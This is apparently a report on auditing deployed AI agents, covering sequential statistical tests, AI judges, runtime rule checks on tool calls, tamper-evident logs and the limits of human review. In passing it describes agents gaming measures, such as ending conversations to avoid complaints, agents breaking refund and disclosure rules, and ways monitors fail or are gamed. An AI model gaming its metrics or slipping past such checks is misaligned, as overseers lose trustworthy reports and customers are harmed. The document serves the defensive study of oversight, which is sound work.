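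Pooling all the data since January does not solve the problem. The pooled result still varies by chance, so an auditor who checks it daily and stops at the first bad result is more likely to raise a false alarm than one who checks it once. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a method designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The method met that target when they checked the result once, but its error rate soon passed 10% when they checked repeatedly as data arrived.

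The auditor could make each test stricter than the last. One scheme halves the permitted chance of a false alarm each time, so that the total never exceeds 5%. By the tenth test, however, the permitted chance is only 0.005%, and the test will miss all but very large changes.

### A test that works like a bet

A sequential test keeps its false-alarm rate however often the auditor looks. One popular version imagines a gambler who bets that the system breaks the rules more often than the company tolerates. If she gets rich, the system is probably at fault. The test has four steps:

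1. The auditor chooses the tolerated breach rate, *p₀*, and the acceptable chance of a false alarm, *α*.
2. The gambler starts with a wealth of €1.
3. Someone labels each action as a breach (*x* = 1) or not (*x* = 0), and the auditor multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + *λ*(*x* − *p₀*). The stake, *λ*, can be any number from 0 to 1/*p₀*, but the auditor must choose it before seeing the label.
4. The auditor raises the alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/*α*.

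With a tolerated breach rate of 0.1%, an *α* of 0.001 and a stake of 4, each breach multiplies the gambler's wealth by about 5, each clean action reduces it by 0.4%, and the alarm sounds when it reaches €1,000.

As long as the breach rate is no higher than 0.1%, these bets are at best fair, so the gambler cannot expect to end up with more than her original €1. By Ville's inequality, she then has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching €1,000. Because this limit holds however long she plays, the auditor can check after every action without raising the risk of a false alarm.

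If the breach rate is 0.5% instead, her wealth grows by about 0.4% per action on average. She reaches €1,000 after roughly 1,700 labelled actions, including eight or nine breaches.

The auditor does not know in advance how bad a fault will be. A stake of 4 is close to ideal for a rate of 0.5%, but it loses money at 0.2%, so the test would probably miss the smaller fault. The auditor can divide the €1 between two gamblers with different stakes and add up their wealth. If one of them has the right stake, this delays the alarm by at most about 10%. Alternatively, the auditor can adjust the stake as results come in.

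### Faults that begin late

The basic test is slow to detect a fault that follows a long period of good behaviour. While the breach rate stays at 0.1%, the gambler loses money, and after 10,000 actions she typically has less than a billionth of a euro. If the rate then rises to 0.5%, she needs about 7,600 actions to reach €1,000, instead of the 1,700 she would need without the earlier losses. If the fault begins after a full day at 100 labelled actions a second, she needs about 14 hours to reach €1,000.

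CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method from the 1950s, avoids this. In betting terms, the auditor tops the gambler's wealth up to €1 whenever it falls below that amount, so the gambler always has at least €1 when a fault begins, however long the system has behaved well. This is equivalent to starting a new test at every action and raising the alarm when any of the tests reaches the threshold, which is how Podkopaev and Ramdas describe turning a sequential test into a change detector.

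Topping up gives the gambler endless new chances, so a false alarm will come eventually. The auditor can only guarantee that the average wait for one is at least 1/*α* labelled actions. With a threshold of €1,000, the guaranteed minimum is just 10 seconds at 100 actions a second, although the true average is much longer. To guarantee an average of at least a year, the auditor needs a threshold of about €3.2 billion. But because the gambler's wealth grows exponentially during a fault, she reaches that threshold in about 5,400 actions, or 54 seconds.

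### Ignoring harmless changes

Many changes in live data are harmless. A shop may get more requests in Polish, for instance, and its agent may handle them just as well. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore measure errors and raise the alarm only when the error rate exceeds the old one by more than a chosen tolerance. They tested this on a program that reads handwritten digits, after blurring the images, drawing zigzags over them or moving the digits in a random direction. Only moving the digits, which looks to a person like the mildest of the three changes, consistently did enough harm to matter.

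When nobody can name a tolerable breach rate, an auditor can compare the current system with the approved version. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) sent prompts to two versions of a model, used software to score how toxic the answers were, and used a small neural network to test whether the scores differed. In one experiment, they produced several versions of Llama 3 by retraining it to undo its safety training. Within 2,000 answers, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, with false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs. The test can also be set to tolerate small differences.

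### How labels set the delay

How long it takes to detect a fault depends on how fast labels arrive and how large the fault is. The table assumes a system that takes 100 actions a second, a tolerated breach rate of 0.1%, an alarm at €1,000 and a well-chosen stake.

| New breach rate | Labelled actions needed | Delay if software labels every action | Delay if people label one action in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
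| 0.2% | about 17,900 | 3 minutes | 2 days |
| 0.5% | about 1,700 | 17 seconds | 4.7 hours |
| 1% | about 490 | 5 seconds | 1.4 hours |

Labelling one action in 1,000 means labelling one every ten seconds, which requires six people working at all times if each case takes a minute. If rule-breaking rises to 0.5% of actions, they need 4.7 hours to detect it. In that time the system takes 1.7 million actions and breaks the rules about 8,500 times, compared with about nine times before detection when labelling is automatic.

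To detect a change sooner, the company has to get reliable labels sooner. A faster computer would hardly help, because the calculation is only one multiplication per label. Some rules are easy to label quickly. For example, software can instantly compare a refund with a spending limit. But deciding whether an agent misled a customer takes judgement, and many companies now use another language model to do it.

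### AI judges as a source of labels

An AI judge is a language model with instructions to grade another system's output. It can label every action, but it makes mistakes, and when breaches are rare even a small error rate produces mostly false flags. The share of actions it flags is:

*share flagged = sensitivity × breach rate + false-flag rate × (1 − breach rate)*

A judge might catch 90% of real breaches (its sensitivity) and wrongly flag 1% of clean actions (its false-flag rate). When 0.1% of actions are breaches, this judge flags 1.09% of all actions, and more than nine in ten of those flags are wrong. If the breach rate rises fivefold to 0.5%, the share of actions flagged rises by only about a third, to 1.45%.

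A sequential test can still detect the change using the flawed judge's labels. It needs about 13,000 labels instead of 1,700, but at 100 a second that takes just over two minutes, far less time than six careful people would need.

This only works if the judge's error rates are known and stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them on cases that people have also labelled and using them to correct the measured rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds such estimates into a test that keeps its stated false-alarm rate. But estimating a false-flag rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 clean cases, or roughly 160 hours of human labelling at a minute per case.

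The judge can also change. If its false-flag rate rises from 1% to 1.4%, it flags 1.49% of actions, more than it would after a fivefold rise in breaches. A supplier could cause this by updating the judge's model, even if the agent stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a sequential test that uses human labels to tell whether the system or the judge has changed. A company can also have the judge grade the same set of old cases every day, since any change in those grades must come from the judge.

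People and AI judges can share the labelling. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model labels most cases and a few true labels are used to estimate and subtract its bias. The team tested it on a small language model whose exam questions became harder from step 200, with one true label and 15 AI labels at each step. The average error passed the limit at step 280. A test using only the true labels raised the alarm at about step 530, compared with about step 500 for the combined method and about step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied its AI labels. The gain is useful but modest, and the team accepted a false-alarm risk of up to 25%, which is far too high for most businesses.

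Choosing which cases people see can save more time. In the example above, 8% of the judge's flags are real breaches before the fault and 31% afterwards. If the six reviewers checked only a random selection of flagged cases, they would need about 32 labels to detect the change, which would take a little over five minutes instead of 4.7 hours. They would never see the breaches that the judge misses, though, so they should also review some unflagged cases. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that decides at random whether to send each case to a person, within a fixed budget, and keeps its statistical guarantee throughout. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents a framework that lets an auditor use earlier results to decide what to test next and stop at any time.

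### Turning compliance into a live score

In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) criticises the "compliance fiction", the idea that a system that complied when it was assessed still complies later. She proposes "governance from metrics" instead, which means measuring compliance continuously while the system is in use.

The open-source program govllm looks for changes in a model's behaviour while the model is in use. AI judges score each answer on criteria such as privacy and transparency, and the program combines the scores using weights that the operator chooses. It stops sending work to a model that falls below the minimum on any criterion. If the judges disagree strongly about an answer, the program sends it to a person, because the law may be unclear on that point. A new model needs human approval before it goes into use, and the program suspends it if its scores later drop.

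The models used as judges are the weak point. Dussert tested four small models on 49 cases with known answers, each broken down into yes-or-no questions. Averaged over three question orders, they agreed with the correct answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Reordering the questions lowered one judge's agreement on privacy by 25 percentage points. The least accurate judge, Mistral 7B, gave reasons that matched its scores 93% of the time, so its explanations would look convincing to anyone who did not check the answers.

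Giving each criterion to the judge that was best at it raised agreement to 72.6%. That figure is probably too high, because Dussert chose and tested the judges on the same cases. There were at most ten cases per criterion, so all these percentages are rough. She did not test the program's drift detection on live data. Her case for continuous measurement is good, but these judges are too inaccurate to decide on their own which models a company may use.

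Dussert used small models so that the program could run on a single laptop without sending data to outside suppliers. Larger models are usually better judges, but they can still be biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases, such as being swayed by an answer's length or position, and found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, was highly susceptible to several of them. Developers often include a few graded examples in a judge's instructions, and *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that an unbalanced mix of "accept" and "reject" examples could inflate the accuracy that the judge reported for another system, but did not lower it. This error would favour a company measuring its own compliance. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at least four sets of them.

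### Monitoring hiring tools for discrimination

Fairness is easier to measure in one respect, because comparing how often a hiring tool advances men and women requires only the tool's decisions, not a judgement of whether each one was right. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) adapts the betting test to such comparisons. In each round, the gambler bets on the difference between the tool's decisions on one person from each group. If the tool treats both groups alike, she cannot expect to gain.

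If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, a gambler with a well-chosen stake and an *α* of 5% would raise an alarm after about 270 pairs of applicants. If the tool advanced 35% of women instead, the gambler would need about 1,100 pairs, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the wait. A large employer might get that many applicants in a week, while a small one might need years.

Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on data about credit defaults, incomes and health insurance. In one experiment they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, and the test detected the change while staying within its false-alarm limit. Repeating an ordinary test without correction was occasionally quicker, but only at settings where it also flagged fair models as unfair more than half the time. With a correction, the ordinary test was usually slower than the betting test. The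 betting test may miss brief unfairness, and it cannot show whether a gap has a lawful explanation.

In Europe, the harder problem is finding out which group each applicant belongs to. EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process data on ethnicity, religion or health without a specific exception, such as freely given consent, and an applicant who wants the job is hardly free to refuse. The EU AI Act allows some use of such data to find bias, but *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that this covers developing a system, not monitoring it in use. The paper was written before the Digital Omnibus became law, and the proposal it examined kept that restriction.

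In their solution, an independent third party asks applicants for the data after they know the outcome. The third party codes each answer as a number, for example 1, and adds a random number, say 57. It sends 58 to the employer, keeps −57 and deletes the original. Neither number alone reveals the answer, but cryptographic software can combine millions of these pairs and report only group statistics, such as the share of women who got an interview. The third party also creates a pair of numbers for each applicant who declines to answer, so the employer cannot tell who took part.

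He and colleagues tested the system at a large European job platform. It processed 1.78 million applications for 8,429 jobs in about 46 minutes, which is fast enough for daily monitoring. However, the platform itself acted as the third party, and the test used only age and gender, which candidates had already given voluntarily. The results could also be biased if some groups are less willing to answer.

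The platform did not use the system to raise automatic alarms, mainly because the team could not agree on thresholds. European law has no equivalent of the American rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as a warning sign. Daily monitoring would also bring back the problem of repeated tests. The data covered 558 job titles, so if the dashboard showed one 95% confidence interval for each, about 28 would suggest a gap each day even if the platform treated everyone equally. A sequential test for each title, with a threshold made stricter to account for the number of titles, would prevent most of these false alarms.

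### Outcomes that arrive late

Some labels arrive long after the action. A lender learns that a loan was a mistake when the borrower stops paying, and a retailer may learn that it wrongly refused a refund only when the customer complains. If complaints take ten days to arrive, a system that takes 100 actions a second will take 86 million in the meantime. The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas accepts late labels but, like any test, cannot detect a fault before the evidence arrives.

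Late labels can also mislead, because bad outcomes are often known before good ones. An angry customer may complain the same day, but the company can be sure a customer is satisfied only once the time for complaints has passed. An auditor who counts labels as they come in will therefore overestimate the failure rate among recent decisions. Waiting the same number of days before counting each decision avoids this, but changes in behaviour then take longer to detect.

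Other signals are available immediately. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) recommends monitoring changes in an agent's memory, tools and workload, and calls for rules on which changes should trigger new tests. Such a change is a reason to have people review some cases immediately, but it doesn't prove a fault, because an agent that suddenly starts consulting different notes may still be making good decisions.

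### Rare and severe harms

A statistical test can detect a rise in the breach rate only after some breaches have happened. With a threshold of €1,000, it takes eight or nine breaches to detect a fivefold rise, however rare breaches are. If the tolerated rate is one in 10 million and the true rate rises to five in 10 million, the test needs about 17 million labelled actions, which takes two days at 100 actions a second. Eight or nine breaches could be acceptable if each is a €20 mistake, but not if each deletes a customer's database.

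For severe harms, the company can count near misses instead, such as when a hard block stops an agent from deleting files. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a rise in their rate shows up sooner. The company has to assume that near misses and disasters have the same causes, which may not be true for an unusual failure.

*Beyond Component Testing* recommends searching for rare failures in test environments before they happen in live use, for example by replaying past tasks with altered details or making a tool break halfway through a task. Because testers choose difficult cases on purpose, they can learn that a failure is possible but not how often it will occur in normal use.

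### Measures that stop working

A measure can lose its value once people or software optimise for it, as when a retailer pays its supplier for every complaint the agent closes. If the retailer instead judges the agent by the number of complaints, the agent may learn to end conversations before customers can complain. A sequential test on complaints would not raise an alarm, because complaints would fall even as the service got worse.

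Compliance scores have the same problem. Govllm can send work to whichever model scores highest, so a company may gradually shift to models that its judges score highly. Some of those models will comply better, but others may only write in a style that raises their scores. To tell the difference, the company can have people label a random sample of cases and keep those labels away from developers and out of any training data. If the judges' scores rise while the human labels show no improvement, the judges have become a poor measure of compliance.

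The company may also benefit from a monitor that rarely raises an alarm. It usually chooses the tolerated rate, the labels and the stake, and it could restart the test whenever the gambler's wealth approached the threshold. An outside auditor who saw only that there were no alarms would not notice. Continuous auditing in accounting offers a partial remedy, a log of the auditors' own actions that a third party controls and nobody can edit. For a sequential test, the log would record every setting, label and restart, so the outside auditor could repeat the calculation and have people relabel some of the cases.

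## Checking each agent action against rules

A runtime check compares each action with the rule before the action takes effect, whereas a statistical test needs several breaches before it can raise an alarm. If the runtime check detects a breach, it stops the action, so the detection and stopping delays are both close to zero. Limits on trading orders are enforced this way, but most legal duties cannot be reduced to a numerical limit, and many depend on what happened earlier. For example, a customer-service agent may read out a delivery address to the person who lives there but not to a stranger, although the words are the same.

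### From a written rule to a check

A company can turn a rule into a runtime check in three stages:

1. Software records the agent's work as a series of typed events, such as a customer's message, a tool call (a request to a database or payment system) and the result that the tool returns.
2. Someone writes the rule as a condition on that record.
3. Before each action, the software tests the condition and then allows the action, blocks it or escalates it to a person.

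An agent may be required to verify a customer's identity before it discloses personal data. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote a version of this rule in code for an online shop. In one test case, a customer wants to return a camera and gives an order number. With an existing safeguard, in which a second language model judged the agent's output, the agent immediately opened the order and disclosed its details. Under the coded rule, the agent can open an order only if it has already found the customer by email address, the order exists, and the order belongs to that customer.

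If the retailer's refund agent had the same rule, the record of a similar conversation might look like this:

| Event | What the software records | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Message | A customer asks to return a camera and gives an order number | None needed |
| 2. Tool call | The agent tries to open the order | Block, because the agent has not verified the customer |
| 3. Tool call | The agent looks up an email address that the customer has now given | Allow |
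| 4. Result | The address belongs to customer 17 | None needed |
| 5. Tool call | The agent tries again to open the order, which belongs to customer 17 | Allow |
| 6. Tool call | The agent tries to open a second order, which belongs to customer 32 | Escalate to staff |

After blocking the call at event 2, the software tells the agent why, so the agent can ask for an email address and continue the conversation. The rule's wording matters at event 6, where a looser rule that required only "an identity check earlier in the conversation" would have let customer 17 see somebody else's order.

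Even the stricter rule accepts anyone who knows the customer's email address. The software enforces the shop's definition of "verified" perfectly, whether or not that definition is adequate.

Kamath and colleagues compared agents that had the rules only in their instructions with agents whose tool calls also went through the checks. Without the checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a conformance rate of 77.4%. In one case it tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account, although its instructions allowed only the original payment method or a gift card. With the checks, conformance rose to 100%, and the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. The 100% follows from the design, since the software refuses every call that breaks the coded rule. The rise in correctly completed tasks is more informative, because blocking the agent's calls might have reduced how much it got done.

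The rule about opening orders, like a trading limit, still applies after the agent changes. But it does not cover a new tool until someone adds it, so the software should block unfamiliar tools by default.

The rules also change, and a new rule affects every agent at once. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends first running a new rule without enforcing it and logging which actions it would have blocked.

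### Testing data protection rules on four agents

The same method can cover parts of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) coded four of its duties and tested them on a shopping assistant, an airline's service agent, an agent with access to medical records and a bank's agent for checking new customers.

The software records six types of event: a user's message, the agent's reply, a tool call, a tool result, a consent and a request to erase data. It labels events with the kinds of personal data they contain and the purposes they serve. The company lists in advance the permitted purposes and the data each one needs. The shopping assistant, for example, may use an email address and an order number for customer support, but only an email address for marketing. A consent counts only if it comes from the company's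 own opt-in system, so a customer's message saying "I already agreed to marketing yesterday" does not count as one.

All four agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The team set it up to carry out requests without objecting, so that the results would reflect the checks and not the model's caution. The team tested each agent in 400 conversations designed to provoke a violation and 100 harmless ones. Without the checks, the agents committed the intended violation in 1,033 of the 1,600 hostile conversations. With the checks and correct labels, the checks let no violations through and flagged no harmless conversations.

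For comparison, the team tried Microsoft's Presidio, which looks for personal data in each message or tool call separately. It caught much of the unnecessary data collection but hardly any of the marketing without consent, because it does not track whether the customer consented earlier.

The perfect score depends on perfect labels. To see what happens otherwise, the team randomly deleted some of the data labels before the software checked the rules:

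| Duty | What the software checks | Violations missed with 10% of labels deleted | With 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person agreed to this purpose beforehand | 5–10% | 37–53% |
| Purpose limitation | The purpose is on the company's list | 0% | 0% |
| Data minimisation | The tool call contains only data that the purpose needs | 2–3% | 20–45% |
| Erasure | The agent does not disclose a person's data after a request to erase it | 0–12% | 16–60% |

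The ranges cover the four agents. The team deleted labels for data but not for purposes, so the zeros in the second row are less reassuring than they look. In a separate test, when the software added wrong labels at a rate of 10%, up to 16% of harmless conversations triggered an alarm.

The checks took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to write an answer. However, the team labelled data by searching for simple text patterns. A language model would probably label free text more accurately but take far longer.

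Kahani and colleagues describe their code as one reasonable reading of the law. When they used a language model to judge 251 of the violations against the text of the GDPR, its judgments matched theirs in 88% of cases overall but only 71% of those about consent. They attribute the lower figure to real ambiguity about when a company needs consent. Their software also skips the consent check for any purpose that the company has marked as a "legitimate interest", another lawful ground for using data. A lawyer has to decide whether that label is justified, and no runtime check will reveal a wrong one.

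Other GDPR duties, such as assessing risks in advance and reporting data breaches, fall on the organisation. An agent could therefore pass every check while the organisation using it breaks the law.

### Intercepting every action

A rule check must run at a point where it can stop the agent. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Aegis reads each tool call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. That delay is short enough for an agent that takes 10 actions a second, one after another, because it has 100 milliseconds for each, but it is too long for a high-frequency trader competing in races of a few millionths of a second.

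Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but its developers had selected them, so the result does not indicate what share of real attacks it would stop. It also flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. At that rate, a million harmless calls a day would lead to 12,000 mistaken interruptions.

Checking tool calls alone may not be enough. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) divides the access a company needs into five "planes". On the reasoning plane, software examines what the agent intends to do, on whose behalf and after which earlier actions. It then enforces its decision through the other four planes, which are the network, the identity system (which manages accounts and permissions), the machines the agent runs on and the data stores. Software can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when it writes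 the log.

Besides allowing or blocking an action, the software can pause it, escalate it, defer it until some condition holds, alter it, undo it afterwards or reduce the agent's permissions. If the refund agent requests a customer's whole file, for instance, the software could remove the date of birth and let the rest through. When one agent delegates work to another, the second gets only the permissions that everyone in the chain already had. A refund agent that may not change bank details therefore cannot get another agent to change them.

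Tallam built the decision-making component, which made each decision in less than 10 microseconds. The complete design has not yet been tested with a working agent.

A retailer that rents its agent sees only the requests that reach its own systems, while the supplier, which runs the model, can see the agent's plans. The retailer can check those requests without anyone's permission, but it needs a contract term to see anything else.

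Someone must also decide what the agent does when the checking software fails. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that the agent should stop if the law requires the checks. If a refund agent stops, customers wait. An agent that keeps a hospital's equipment supplied might need a manual backup, because stopping it could do more harm than an unchecked action.

### What an action log can prove

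Software that intercepts every action can also record it, which gives auditors much better evidence than a company's description of its procedures. But a company under investigation has a reason to alter its log. Nian and colleagues grade protection against this on four levels:

- At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but nothing protects the content of each one.
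- At level 2, each entry contains a hash of the one before, a short code calculated from its content. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which no longer matches the copy in the next entry.
- At level 3, the software also signs the entries with a secret key, so an outsider can verify them without trusting the company's system.

Aegis keeps logs at level 3. Even so, a company that holds the key could rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. An auditor can prevent this by collecting the latest hash every day, because a rewritten log would not match the hashes already collected.

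Signatures protect only what the log contains. If a rule requires a manager's approval for some refunds, a log that lists every refund but has no field for approvals can't show whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues call such a rule "undecidable" from the record. It therefore makes sense to write the rules before deciding what to log.

An auditor also needs to know which rules applied when an agent acted. The system in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) stores a hash of the rulebook with each decision, so that an investigator can identify the version in force. To protect privacy, it records that a request included, say, an email address but not the address itself, so the investigator cannot fully reconstruct the decision. A complete log would allow that, but would itself be a large store of personal data. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests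 keeping one log of decisions, which auditors can read freely, and another of contents, which they can open only to investigate an incident.

With all of this in place, the retailer could use a log to prove that the agent applied version 12 of its refund rules to every request last year, but not that version 12 complied with consumer law.

### Words that are hard to turn into code

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. Rules make decisions consistent and predictable, while standards let the person deciding take account of circumstances (Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). Software can check a rule directly, but it cannot check in the same way whether an action was "fair" or "reasonable", because no field in the record contains the answer.

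If the retailer promises refunds for requests made "within a reasonable time", it could define that as 60 days. The software would refuse a customer who applied on day 61 after two months in hospital. The company also tends to choose the number, as Meta did when its audit treated 72 hours as "without undue delay". A better approach is to code only the clear cases. The agent could approve valid requests within 30 days, refuse those after two years and escalate the rest to staff. The share of requests escalated determines how many staff the retailer needs.

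Applying even a precise rule can require interpreting language. Under the erasure rule, the agent must not disclose a person's data after that person has asked for it to be deleted. A customer who writes "I never want to hear from you again" may be asking for deletion, or may only want the marketing emails to stop. A reply that mentions "your appointment at the cancer clinic" reveals health data without using any field marked "health". Software has to label both messages before it can check them against the rules, and it will sometimes label them wrongly.

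Language models can also translate a written policy into code, and Kamath and colleagues found that leading models could do this for their system. This saves time, but the software will enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one, so the person who wrote the policy should read some examples of what the code would allow and block.

### Harmless steps, harmful sequence

An agent may have permission to read the customer database and to send emails. If it reads the database and then emails the contents to an outsider, each step passes when checked separately, but together they leak data. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* therefore proposes rules about the whole sequence of actions, such as blocking outside emails once the agent has read confidential data. The software can apply such rules quickly by keeping a short summary, such as the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the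 number of steps it has taken and whether a person has approved the task, instead of rereading the full record each time.

That rule is blunt, because an agent that had opened one confidential file could not email anyone outside the company for the rest of the task. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) refine it in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* by tracking which earlier events may have influenced each action. One of their rules blocks an outside message only if it depends on both confidential data and an untrusted source, such as a supplier's document that might contain hidden instructions. On standard tests, their system was about as secure as a stricter method of controlling information flow, and the agents completed considerably more of their tasks. Palumbo and colleagues say the guarantee fails if the rule permits something unsafe or the recorded facts are wrong.

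Rules of this kind also cover only the sequences that someone has thought of, and the events in a sequence may be spread across several companies' records. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents from different organisations can together cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. For example, a retailer's agent might tell a courier's agent that a parcel contains medicine, and the courier's agent might tell the neighbour who accepts it. Each agent could be following its own company's rules. Harms that show up only in totals across many actions still need statistical tests.

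### The workload of human approval

When software cannot decide, the usual fallback is to ask a person. The time this takes is easy to calculate:

*reviewer-hours a day = actions a day × share escalated × seconds per case ÷ 3,600*

If an agent takes a million actions a day, the software escalates 1% of them and each takes 30 seconds, the reviewers need about 83 hours a day. That is 12 people working seven hours each. Thirty seconds is enough to read a short request but not to investigate it, so the table also shows the hours for a five-minute review:

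| Share of actions escalated | Cases a day | Reviewer-hours at 30 seconds each | Reviewer-hours at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 833 | 8,333 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 83 | 833 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.3 | 83 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.8 | 8.3 |

False alarms could take up much of this time. Aegis objected to 1.2% of harmless calls. If the checks wrongly escalated the same share of actions, reviewers would spend 100 hours a day on actions that were fine.

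The workload is also heaviest when careful review matters most. Four reviewers on duty around the clock could barely handle 1% of a million actions. If a fault raised the share needing review to 5%, the backlog would grow by about 1,600 cases an hour. The company would then have to keep customers waiting, stop the agent or let reviewers approve cases they had barely read.

### How well reviewers catch mistakes

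Reviewers often stop looking closely long before a backlog forms. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for approval by default before running a command. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most were probably safe, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

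To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check based on a language model blocked 89% of the same commands.

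Using both the testers and the automatic check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six dangerous commands that the check had allowed.

Anthropic has an interest in these results, since it was about to make the automatic check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss more than half. The automatic check also missed 11% of them. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports more generally that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

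Older research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, suggests the same. People overlook problems when the machine gives no warning, and follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Green cites findings that training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output do not remove the bias, and that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

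Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the policies assign people a task that, according to most of the evidence, they cannot do reliably. Second, because a person still appears to be in control, an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm with less scrutiny, and junior officials are blamed for failures instead of the managers who chose the system. Green would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval.

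Much of this evidence concerns officials who use predictions about people, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending. Approving an agent's actions is a different task, and it is sometimes easier because a reviewer can spot some errors, such as a €20,000 refund for a €200 camera, without having to predict what someone will do. Green's objection is strongest where companies ask people to approve many similar requests in a row.

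### Reserving review for the actions that matter

The best reply to Green is to have people review far fewer actions and give them more time for each. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues for selective approval, in which software first checks the sequence of actions so far and then shows the reviewer the relevant facts. In the table above, reviewing 100 actions a day for five minutes each takes the same 8.3 hours as reviewing 1,000 for 30 seconds each.

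Claude Code usage data offer some support for this. Users rejected only 3% of requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. This doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully, because plans may contain more to disagree with. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The obvious actions to review are those that are irreversible or involve a lot of money. Besides large refunds, the retailer could require approval for any deletion of customer records. An approval requirement enforced by the cloud provider, like a one-day delay on deletions, could have saved PocketOS's data, and it would have interrupted staff very rarely.

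Disclosures of personal data are harder to fit into this scheme. Nobody can take back an email, so every message containing personal data is irreversible, and a busy agent may send thousands a day. The retailer could let the agent write to a customer's verified address without approval and require a reviewer to approve messages to anyone else. That would leave fewer messages to review, but it would miss a message sent to the right customer with another customer's details in it. To catch those errors, the retailer would have to rely on software to label the data correctly.

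A company can also measure how well its reviewers perform, as Green's proposal would require. It could occasionally insert a request that reviewers should reject, as Anthropic did, and never carry it out even if they approve it. If reviewers caught only 14 of 100 such requests, an auditor should give their approvals very little weight, and the company should find another way to control those actions.

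## Outcome duties and automated supervision

Someone has to update runtime checks whenever an agent gets a new tool. A public authority overseeing thousands of companies cannot follow every such change. It can instead require a result, such as lawful handling of personal data, and hold each company responsible for that result however its agent behaves. It can also automate its own supervision to notice bad results sooner.

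### Responsibility for the result

An outcome duty states what a company must achieve and lets it choose the method. Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must follow the law's principles and be able to prove it. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing to use an AI agent is a decision about how to process data, so the organisation cannot blame the agent for what follows. The duty applies to every version of the agent, including one whose behaviour has changed because of notes it wrote.

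The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and the way it then recovered debts from them did serious, lasting damage. The authority tried to blame the software, arguing that no person had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that uses a system's output is responsible for that use.

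British financial regulation takes a similar approach. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and its Senior Managers Regime makes named managers personally responsible for parts of the business. At the request of the FCA's board, Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, reviewed how AI could change retail finance. *The Mills Review* (2026) reports that no firm argued for changing the accountability model. The law firm A&O Shearman says in its note, *Report issued by the Mills Review*, that both regimes will stay as they are, though it expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

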